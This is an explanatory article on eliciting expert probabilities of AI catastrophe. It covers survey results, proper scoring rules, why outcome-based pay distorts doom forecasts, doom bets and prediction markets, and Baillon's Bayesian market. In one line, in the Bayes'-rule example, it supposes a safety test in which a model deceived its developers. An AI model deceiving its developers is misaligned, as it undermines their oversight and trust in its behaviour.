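# Eliciting expert probabilities of AI catastrophe: Bayesian markets, peer betting and their practical limits

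## What is being asked when experts give a probability of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by artificial intelligence that meets a stated threshold of harm, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. None has happened, so governments and researchers who want to know how likely one is have to ask people, usually AI researchers or practised forecasters. Economists use the term "belief elicitation" for designing ways to ask such questions. They usually pay forecasters according to what happens, but this fails for an event that may be decades away and may leave nobody alive to be paid. They have therefore designed mechanisms that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Two of these, the Bayesian market and peer betting, need only yes-or-no answers. Nobody is known to have used either on a panel of experts in AI risk.

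The number an expert gives is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly she believes that something will happen, from 0 (certain it will not) to 1 (certain it will). It can't be checked by repetition, the way spinning a roulette wheel a few thousand times checks the probability that it lands on red, but betting gives it a definite meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. If the ticket is worth exactly $10 to someone, her probability of rain is 10%. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake, because they know different things or weigh what they know differently.

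Some experts who give probabilities of AI catastrophe have little confidence in them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk from AI at 10 to 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also said anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Decisions still depend on these guesses. According to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, from the Australian outlet IDM, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. A regulator who believed the figure was 0.1% would have much less reason to intervene.

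AI researchers are an obvious group to ask. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the best-known surveys of them, warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that these researchers, though experts in AI, may lack general forecasting skill. Others doubt that asking for these probabilities deserves the attention it gets. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

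### What elicitation adds to simple asking

Most published figures come from simple asking, in which experts are asked for their beliefs for no pay or a flat fee. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment mechanisms, explains why this may work poorly even when nobody wants to lie. Working out what one believes takes effort. A respondent on a flat fee earns the same whether or not she makes that effort, so if money were her only motive she would not make it, however small it was. Real experts are also motivated by curiosity and reputation, which Lehmann's model leaves out, and how far those motives sustain their effort through a long questionnaire is an empirical question.

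Effort here means seeking a signal, the private information or conclusion that leads a respondent to one answer rather than another. Her belief before the signal is her prior, and her belief after it is her posterior. For example, an expert might start at 5%, then study a safety test in which a model deceived its developers and judge that result three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by three, from 5:95 to 15:95, so her posterior is about 14%.

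When the outcome will become known, a proper scoring rule gives people a reason both to look for signals and to report the result honestly. It is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of

(p − o)²

where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q, and reports p, expects a penalty of

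q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report affects only the first term on the right, and that term is zero when p = q. If she thinks rain has a 20% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

Research can reduce the second term, q(1 − q), which is largest at 50% and shrinks as her belief moves towards 0 or 1. Suppose she starts at 50%, and an afternoon's research would move her to 20% or 80% with equal chance. Her expected penalty is 0.25 without the research and 0.16 with it, whichever way the evidence falls. A flat fee would give her the same pay with or without the research. If her pay is instead $100 times one minus the penalty, the research raises her expected pay by $9, and she will do it if c is below that.

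All this requires a value for o. If o will never be known, a mechanism can only compare respondents' answers with one another, which makes the exercise a game among the respondents. Designers of such games aim for a truthful equilibrium, in which no respondent expects to gain by misreporting if everyone else reports truthfully. Suppose two engineers inspect the same bridge separately, and each earns $50 if their verdicts match. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium if each takes her own finding as the best guess at the other's. The condition that everyone else reports truthfully matters, because the engineers could also earn the $50 by agreeing beforehand to say "safe". Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her expected earnings does best by reporting honestly, whatever other people do. For this reason, Lehmann advises against comparing answers when someone can check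 the truth.

### Which event, and by when

People in the field call their probability of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Scribner points out that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. No payment scheme can fix a question that respondents interpret differently.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 shows how much estimates depend on the definition of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the near future. For long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for coming close to the estimates of another group. The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years (some 800 million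 people today), and extinction, which they defined as a human population below 5,000. For a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and the median AI expert 12%. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The estimates for extinction were therefore four to six times lower than those for catastrophe, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two groups.

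Grace and colleagues used a third definition. In 2023 they asked AI researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. This overlaps only partly with the XPT's definition of catastrophe. A war run by AI systems that killed a billion people would meet the XPT's definition but not the survey's if humanity later recovered. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would meet only the survey's.

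For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an "existential catastrophe" as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as a population below one million for at least a million years. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. These estimates differ by more than a hundredfold despite the precise definition, so vague wording cannot be the whole source of disagreement.

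Time limits and conditions also change the question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent statements by individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures alone are not enough to rank the three by pessimism, since Hubinger might well agree with Irving about the long run.

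Even when the event is fixed, the format of the answer can greatly change the probability people give. A public survey that accompanied the XPT asked for the risk of human extinction as a percentage in one version and as odds ("1 in ...") in another, each with its own examples of familiar probabilities. The median answer was 5% in the first version and 1 in 15 million in the second. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of its staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts, most of whom already had considered views. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect among experts would still be large.

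A subtler mistake is to confuse what a forecaster believes with what she expects others to say. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question asked forecasters to predict other people's judgments of which scenario of AI progress had come closest to the truth, and the institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. But a forecaster can expect 30% of judges to pick a scenario without believing that the scenario has a 30% chance. The institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. Mechanisms that pay people according to other people's answers have to distinguish a forecaster's own beliefs from her predictions of those answers.

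### Where the estimates stand

The XPT's forecasters last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their figures are out of date. The nearest current equivalent is LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same threshold of more than 10% of people dead within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then.

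| Median probability of an AI catastrophe (over 10% of people dead within five years) | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This table can't be used to infer a trend, because the two panels contain different people and the 2026 figures are conditional. An expert who agreed with both LEAP medians for 2100, and who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, would put the overall probability at 4%. The institute says that risk increases fivefold from the slow scenario to the rapid one. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is about twelvefold, from a very small base.

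The panel's written reasons also show that the word "caused" is ambiguous. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Someone who counts any pandemic or war in which AI played a part is estimating the risk of a broader set of events than someone who counts only those that AI set off.

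Researchers who publish on AI answered a differently worded question, and their median lies between LEAP's slow and rapid figures for 2100. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers that Grace and colleagues received in 2023 to the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of the four variants produced a median of 5% and the fourth 10%, and takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. One of the variants had a limit of a hundred years. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within that period, or they may be giving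 the same round number whatever the question, and the medians do not show which. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This close agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models' answers probably reflect the same published polls.

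The highest recent figures from a large panel come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how their peers reasoned and then revise. Scribner's chart of the results shows estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 ranging from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. LEAP's experts gave 1% by 2030 even if progress is rapid. The two panels almost certainly had different kinds of event in mind, since few people expect false information to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. The threshold also made a large difference within LEAP. Its median expert gave 62% by 2050 for an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but 1% to 5% for the larger catastrophe by the same date.

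It also matters who is asked. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much broader group of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes instead of probabilities. One question was "What worries you most about AI?" In the team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answer to the title question is "Our survey suggests not". This need not contradict the 5% median, because a researcher who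 gives extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number can still name misinformation first when asked what worries them most.

The spread within each group is as important as the medians. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT did not materially move either side. Some of the spread in any such panel is disagreement like this, and some is each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation across all of LEAP's questions. Incentives might reduce the uncertainty that comes from not having thought for long, but they cannot supply evidence that does not yet exist.

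## Why forecasters cannot simply be paid by the outcome

The most direct way to make an expert think harder about AI catastrophe would be to wait for the outcome, score her forecast with a proper scoring rule and pay her according to the score. This could fail for four reasons. The outcome may come too late for her to care about the money. A catastrophe may leave nobody to pay her, or make the money worthless. The survivors may disagree about whether AI caused it. And if governments act on her warning, the event she predicted may never happen.

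When an answer cannot be checked immediately, Lehmann classifies the question by who can observe the truth and when. In one class, only the respondent can observe it, as when a patient in a drug trial reports whether she drank alcohol. Lehmann also puts very long-range forecasts in this class, because the people involved may not live to see the result. In another, nobody can observe the truth any more, as with an eyewitness's account of a crime. In a third, the truth will come out soon, as with a forecast of next quarter's sales, so a proper scoring rule works. The last class contains events that would make the reward meaningless, and Lehmann names global catastrophic risk as an example. His other example is a company that asks an adviser for its risk of bankruptcy and will pay her at the end of the quarter. If the company fails, she gets nothing, so she earns most by reporting zero risk.

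An AI catastrophe by 2030 belongs with the bankrupt company. An AI catastrophe by 2100 also has the problem of long-range forecasts.

### Late, disputed and averted outcomes

In theory, delay is the least serious problem. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if every payment shrinks by the same factor. Lehmann makes this point about forecasts that are unlikely to be checked. People forecasting whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest about all ten even if researchers will repeat only one. Waiting also shrinks a payment's value, so at 4% interest, $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $55 today. If that discount applies equally to both outcomes, the forecaster's best answer stays the same, but she has much less reason to work on it.

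A forecaster also can't learn from her mistakes until the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that forecasters who get delayed feedback make stronger predictions, driven more by their theories.

People may dispute whether AI caused a catastrophe, for example if terrorists released an engineered virus after a chatbot had helped them with part of the work. If a forecaster's pay depends on a judge's verdict, she earns most by reporting the probability of that verdict, which can differ from the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI. She expects a judge to recognise AI's role in 70% of such cases, and sees a 1% chance that the judge will wrongly blame AI otherwise. Her best report is 0.7 × 10% + 0.01 × 90%, or 7.9%. Detailed rules can reduce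 disputes over the cause. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a question titled *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*. The question has a rule for picking the developer of the system "most causally responsible" and a clause for systems that improved themselves, but an investigator would have to survive to apply them.

Another problem is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give the example of an Ebola outbreak, where different forecasts may provoke different responses and the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate. In the case of AI, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if regulators do nothing and 2% if they act, and that they act whenever a trusted forecaster says 10% or more. Any forecast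 of at least 10% then lowers the risk to 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so no forecast she gives can match the resulting risk.

Under the Brier score, her best choice is to say exactly 10%, the lowest figure that makes the regulators act. Her expected penalty is 0.026, compared with 0.052 for saying 20% and more than 0.17 for anything below 10%. Yet 10% is not her estimate of the risk with regulation or without it. The organiser could instead ask for the risk "if regulators do nothing", but nobody can score the answer if they act. Karger and colleagues add that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck".

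### When money loses its value

The size of the distortion in Lehmann's bankruptcy example depends on how much the forecaster values money after the event. Let k be the value to her of a dollar after a catastrophe, as a fraction of its value if no catastrophe happens. It includes the chance that she is alive, that the organiser can still pay and that the shops are open. She believes that the probability of catastrophe is p, and has to choose a report r. If her pay is one minus the Brier penalty, its expected value to her is

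kp[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives kp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, so her best report is

r = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

In effect, she multiplies her odds by k. With p = 10% and k = 0.2, her odds fall from 1:9 to 0.2:9, and she reports about 2.2%. With k = 0, she reports zero unless she is certain of catastrophe.

| Her belief | Report if k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.05 | k = 0 |
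|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.55% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% | 0% |

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. If a forecaster values a dollar after a catastrophe k times as much as a dollar otherwise, any proper scoring rule leads her to report k times her true odds of catastrophe, because she weights each possible payment by its value to her as well as its probability.

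An organiser who knew k could recover each forecaster's belief by dividing her reported odds by k. But k differs between people, and they may not know their own. Two experts who both believe 10%, one with k = 0.5 and the other with k = 0.05, would report 5.3% and 0.55%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that they disagree tenfold. If k is zero, every report is zero, so the organiser cannot recover the forecaster's belief at all.

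The size of this bias depends on the definition of catastrophe. For extinction, k is zero. If a catastrophe kills just over 10% of humanity, most forecasters survive it, and money may keep much of its value. An extra dollar might even be worth more than before to a forecaster left poor in a country where shops still operate. If it were worth twice as much (k = 2), someone who believes the probability is 10% would report 18%. Paying by the outcome must therefore push estimates down for the worst catastrophes, but organisers can't assume it does so for less severe ones.

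The reasoning above applies to forecasters who answer only for the money. Forecasters may have other motives, such as reputation, but reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems because correctly predicting the end of the world brings no lasting admiration.

### Small probabilities earn small rewards

Even if money kept its full value over time, the Brier score would give forecasters little reason to distinguish one small probability from another. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% understates it tenfold, yet adds only the square of the difference, 0.009² or 0.000081, to her expected penalty. If a perfect score earned $1,000 and the worst possible score earned nothing, she would expect to lose about 8 cents. If the payment came in 2100, that loss would be worth less than half a cent today.

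The reward for research is just as small. On the same $100 scale, the afternoon of research that earned $9 for a forecaster who started at 50% would earn her less than one cent if it moved her from 1% to either 0.1% or 1.9%. The difference between 0.1% and 1.9% could matter a great deal to a government.

Forecasting platforms can make this worse by ranking people on how far they beat the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question on which the consensus is 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event won't happen. If she answers 0%, she beats the consensus by only 0.00125 on their measure, while they observe that good forecasters tend to beat it by 0.05 or more per question. If the ranking uses her average, answering this question lowers it even though her answer is perfect, so she does better to skip it. The platform can avoid this problem by adding up the scores instead of averaging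 them.

Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks. It is ln(f), where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Reporting 0.1% instead of a believed 1% lowers her expected score by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

a nat being the unit that natural logarithms produce. That number can't be compared directly with 0.000081, because the two scores have different scales. A fairer test is to compare each with the cost, under the same rule, of reporting 40% instead of a believed 50%. Under the Brier score, the tenfold error at 1% costs less than a hundredth as much as the error at 50%. Under the logarithmic score it costs about 70% as much.

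The logarithmic score has this advantage because it penalizes confident mistakes harshly. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens. No one can pay an infinite penalty, so a scheme with real money has to set a lowest permitted report. If that minimum is 0.01%, which was the XPT superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2030, the worst possible score is about −9.2. Spreading $1,000 over the range from that score to zero makes the tenfold error cost about $1.50, which is nineteen times the Brier figure but still too little to justify an afternoon's work. The harsh penalty also applies only if the catastrophe happens, when the forecaster may no longer care about it.

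### Paying the pessimist in advance

Money would be worthless after a catastrophe, so one remedy is to pay forecasters before it. The Bayesian market does this by settling as soon as the other experts have answered. Near-term proxies and self-resolving markets also avoid waiting for the catastrophe. A simpler arrangement is still a bet on the outcome, but the pessimist receives money now and repays a larger sum if the world is still there on an agreed date.

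Suppose she receives €10,000 and must repay €20,000 after four years, and that 4% a year is the rate at which she trades money now against money later. The repayment is worth €20,000/1.04⁴ today, or about €17,100, but she makes it only if the world survives. She breaks even when

(1 − p) × 17,100 = 10,000,

which gives p of about 41.5%. Above that she should accept the bet, and below it she should decline. More generally, if she receives X and repays Y after T years at an interest rate i, the break-even probability is 1 − (X/Y)(1 + i)^T.

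People have made such bets. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Because Yudkowsky has the money for thirteen years, at 4% interest he breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is only about 17%. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date. Colbourn also owes double what he received, but he has the money for less than four years, so he needs a much higher probability of catastrophe to break even.

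Colbourn had already made a far larger bet on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. A donor who put the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to the donor or an organisation of the donor's choice. Colbourn believed that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom from it was about 90%. He said his median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so by his own estimates the bet was close to break-even before interest.

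Other users of the forum objected that Colbourn should have borrowed the money, since a bank loan, like the bet, needs no repayment if everyone is dead. If humanity survived, he would owe about €11,700 after four years on a €10,000 loan at 4% interest, compared with €20,000 on the bet. The bet's terms were equivalent to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation, so anyone who could borrow more cheaply should have refused it, however pessimistic they were. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but a fall in its price could force him to sell.

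He accepted the terms mainly because he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, and because he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Someone with the same priorities but a lower probability of doom might have accepted them too.

We can infer even less from the bet about the optimist's probability. If he would otherwise have saved the money until 2028, an apocalypse would have made his savings worthless too, so he loses nothing by having lent them. His main worry is that the pessimist won't repay him. The donor calculated that he needed to recover only about 60% of the promised sum to come out ahead, and he trusted Colbourn enough to make the bet. Strangers would want security, which is hard to arrange. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Putting the repayment into escrow would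 defeat the purpose, since the pessimist would have to lock away €20,000 to spend €10,000.

Caplan draws a harsher conclusion from the comparison with borrowing. He has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and thinks that people who took their pessimism seriously obviously would. His argument is reasonable for someone who is nearly certain that the world will end soon, but weak against the more common view that the risk is substantial but well below one half. Someone who sees a 20% chance of doom within four years and borrows €10,000 at 10% a year still expects to repay about €11,700, and is quite likely to spend the following decade in debt.

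Advance payment has a further weakness for eliciting probabilities from a panel in the range where most experts' estimates lie. Someone who discounts at 4% a year would break even on a four-year bet at 5.3% annual interest if they put the chance of doom at 5%, and at 4% if they put it at zero. Experts' borrowing rates easily differ by more than these 1.3 percentage points, so their choices would mostly reflect their finances.

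### Extinction questions on forecasting platforms

Public platforms host questions about extinction anyway. In 2017, jzima posted *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on Metaculus, where forecasters mostly compete for points. In October 2025, the community forecast, based on about 1,800 forecasters, was 1%. The question stays open until 2 January 2100, and nobody can collect points for a correct yes. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader quoted a forecaster who advised assigning "the lowest possible probability" for that reason. The forecaster called the comment "pseudo humorous", but the reader suspected that others took such advice quite seriously.

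It is hard to tell how much this incentive lowers the 1% forecast. Metaculus also has a related question, whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and the forecast there was 33%. Forecasters could survive that event and be rewarded for predicting it, but it is also far more likely than extinction, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive. The XPT is a better comparison because its scoring gave no special reward for saying zero. According to a comment on Manifold, its estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 ran from 1% to 6%, so the Metaculus figure is at the bottom of that range.

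Some forecasters ignore the incentive. When 44 people answered the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, their median was 1% but their mean was 19.1%. The mean could be that high only if a sizeable minority gave large probabilities, for which they could expect no reward.

Platforms also produce forecasts that are hard to reconcile. The same commenter on Manifold multiplied five Metaculus forecasts leading from weak artificial general intelligence by 2027, through superintelligence and a bad transition, to human extinction. The product was 3.6% for this decade alone, while Metaculus gave 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100. The commenter admitted that the steps don't fit together exactly, since a "bad transition", for instance, need not kill anyone. Still, the discrepancy is what the distortion formula would predict, because forecasters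 can expect to see the early steps settled but not the last one.

Manifold's market on extinction before 2030 settles as "no" if at least one human is alive on 1 January of that year. Holders of "yes" shares can profit only by reselling them, which should push the price towards zero. But traders also have little incentive to correct a price that is too high. With real money and three years to go, a trader who bought "no" at 97 cents would earn about 1% a year, less than a savings account pays. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes both points about Manifold's markets on AI extinction and says that their prices "trade more like opinion polls".

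The distortion can spread to markets on other subjects. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a simple model in which an event that makes extinction less likely has a 50% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, there is a one-in-three chance that humanity goes extinct and traders' losses no longer matter to them. A trader should then pay up to 60 cents, rather than 50, for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, because the event's probability given that humanity survives is 60%. Prices in a market on an AI treaty could overstate the treaty's chances for the same reason.

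Most betting on real-money exchanges is about other things. Asterisk (2026) found that sports made up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections accounted for over 80% on Polymarket. The few dozen AI markets it describes, with $25 million in trading, are bets on which company will have the best model on a given date. Polymarket accepts bets on wars that most of its competitors refuse, but in March 2026 it withdrew a market on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon that year. The market had attracted at least $650,000 in trades, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), and critics warned that people with secret military information could profit from such bets.

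An exchange also could not be sure that American regulators would allow a contract on AI catastrophe. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission can ban contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. AI catastrophe is not on that list, but many of the ways it could happen involve war or terrorism. In June 2026 the commission proposed new criteria for judging the public interest, according to Skadden's *CFTC Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Prediction Markets* (2026).

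Some Manifold users have tried to work around the fact that no one can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* would have a panel of experts estimate in 2100 how great the risk had been. A similar market would poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences. Traders who think the risk is high can win if the panel decides that humanity was lucky. But there will only be a panel if humanity survives, and survival is evidence that the risk was low. Suppose a trader thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and so puts the chance of extinction at 50%. If humanity survives and she can collect, there is a 90% chance that the risk was 10%. Even if she expects the panel to identify the true risk perfectly, her best forecast of its estimate is 18%.

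## The Bayesian market: betting on what other experts will answer

An organiser paying experts before the outcome is known has to base the reward on something already observable. Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, uses the other experts' answers. In his Bayesian market, respondents answer yes or no to a question and may then trade, at a random price, an asset worth the share of respondents who answer yes, called the endorsement rate.

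Suppose an organiser asks 100 experts whether they see at least a 5% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. This is a threshold question, which asks whether the respondent's probability is at least a given value. An expert who puts the probability at 2% should say no. Experts who put it at 6% and 12% should both say yes, so telling them apart would take further questions with other thresholds. The asset is worth $1 for each percentage point of the endorsement rate, so if 36 of the 100 experts say yes, it is worth $36.

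### How the market runs

The market has five steps.

1. Each expert tells the organiser yes or no, without seeing anyone else's answer.
2. The organiser draws a price at random. Every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely.
3. Experts who said yes may buy one asset at that price, and experts who said no may sell one. Anyone may decline.
4. The organiser acts as the market maker, the party on the other side of every trade. She sells to the experts who said yes only if more than half of those who said no are willing to sell. She buys from the experts who said no only if more than half of those who said yes are willing to buy.
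5. The organiser counts the answers and pays. A buyer earns the value of the asset minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value. Anyone who did not trade earns nothing.

A seller receives the price and promises to pay whatever the asset turns out to be worth, so she doesn't have to own it first. If the price is $32 and 36 experts say yes, each buyer gains $4 and each seller loses $4. If only 25 say yes, each seller gains $7 and each buyer loses $7.

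The price is random so that experts can neither influence it nor learn from it. They also have to believe that it doesn't depend on their answers. Tereick (2021), in *Making Crowds Wiser*, suggests drawing the price beforehand and sealing it in an envelope. In his variant, each expert gets a separate price, and the organiser learns more by seeing who accepts or refuses at many prices instead of one.

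Baillon wanted a mechanism that respondents could understand. The best-known earlier scheme, Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004, also asks each respondent to predict how often other people will give each answer. Baillon argues that the general public finds these predictions difficult, and that the payment formula is so hard to understand that most researchers who used the truth serum did not explain it. In a Bayesian market, respondents make two binary choices and can calculate their own pay.

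### Why one yes suggests others

The mechanism works only if experts who believe the answer is yes expect more yes answers than those who believe it is no. There is good evidence that people reason this way. In ERIM's *Betting on others reveals yourself*, Baillon gives the examples of sad people, who expect more sadness in others than other people do, and students who cheat in exams, who expect more cheating. This reasoning is consistent with Bayes' rule when someone is unsure how common her own view is, because her own case is evidence about the group. Psychologists used to treat it as a bias, which they called the false-consensus effect.

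Baillon's proof assumes a common prior, meaning that before considering their own signals, all respondents would hold the same belief about how the group will answer. This assumption can fail when experts belong to rival camps. In the running example, the common prior over the endorsement rate is a Beta(3,7) distribution, chosen only for illustration. Its mean is 30%, and it puts 90% of its weight between about 10% and 55%.

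An expert with a Beta(3,7) prior reasons as if she had seen ten answers, three yes and seven no. Her own view counts as an eleventh, so she expects an endorsement rate of 4/11 (36.4%) if it is yes and 3/11 (27.3%) if it is no.

The same reasoning works for other priors. Let w be the endorsement rate if everyone is truthful, and let E denote an average under the common prior. An expert is more likely to find herself among the yes-believers if w is high, so Bayes' rule gives each possible w a weight proportional to w. The rates that the two types of expert expect are therefore

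w1 = E(w²) / E(w) for those who believe yes, and

w0 = E(w(1 − w)) / E(1 − w) for those who believe no.

Baillon (2016), in *A market to read minds*, an earlier working paper, uses this calculation to show that w1 is above the prior mean and w0 below it. Subtracting one from the other gives

w1 − w0 = Var(w) / [E(w)(1 − E(w))],

where Var(w) is the variance of the prior. The more uncertain the experts are about one another's views, the larger the gap. If they already knew the endorsement rate, the variance would be zero and their own opinions would tell them nothing new about the group.

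### Why the truth pays

Suppose all the other experts answer truthfully. An expert who believes yes then values the asset at $36.36, and one who believes no values it at $27.27. Whether they trade depends on the price.

| Price | Experts who said yes | Experts who said no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $27.27 | want to buy | refuse to sell | no trade |
| $27.27 to $36.36 | want to buy | want to sell | trade |
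| Above $36.36 | refuse to buy | want to sell | no trade |

Now consider one expert who believes yes. If she says yes, she buys whenever the price p lies between w0 and w1, and expects to gain w1 − p each time. Since all prices are equally likely, her expected payoff is the integral of w1 − p from w0 to w1, which is

(w1 − w0)² / 2.

In the example, her expected gain is (1/11)²/2, or about 0.0041, which is about 41 cents on a $100 asset. She has a one in eleven chance of trading, and when she does trade, she gains $4.55 on average.

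If she says no, she can only sell. She thinks the asset is worth $36.36, so she would want to sell only above that price. But at those prices the truthful experts who said yes refuse to buy, so the organiser refuses to buy from anyone who said no. Between $27.27 and $36.36 she could sell, but would expect to lose money. At best, then, she can expect to earn nothing from a false answer. The same argument applies in reverse to an expert who believes no, who also expects to earn 41 cents by telling the truth, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

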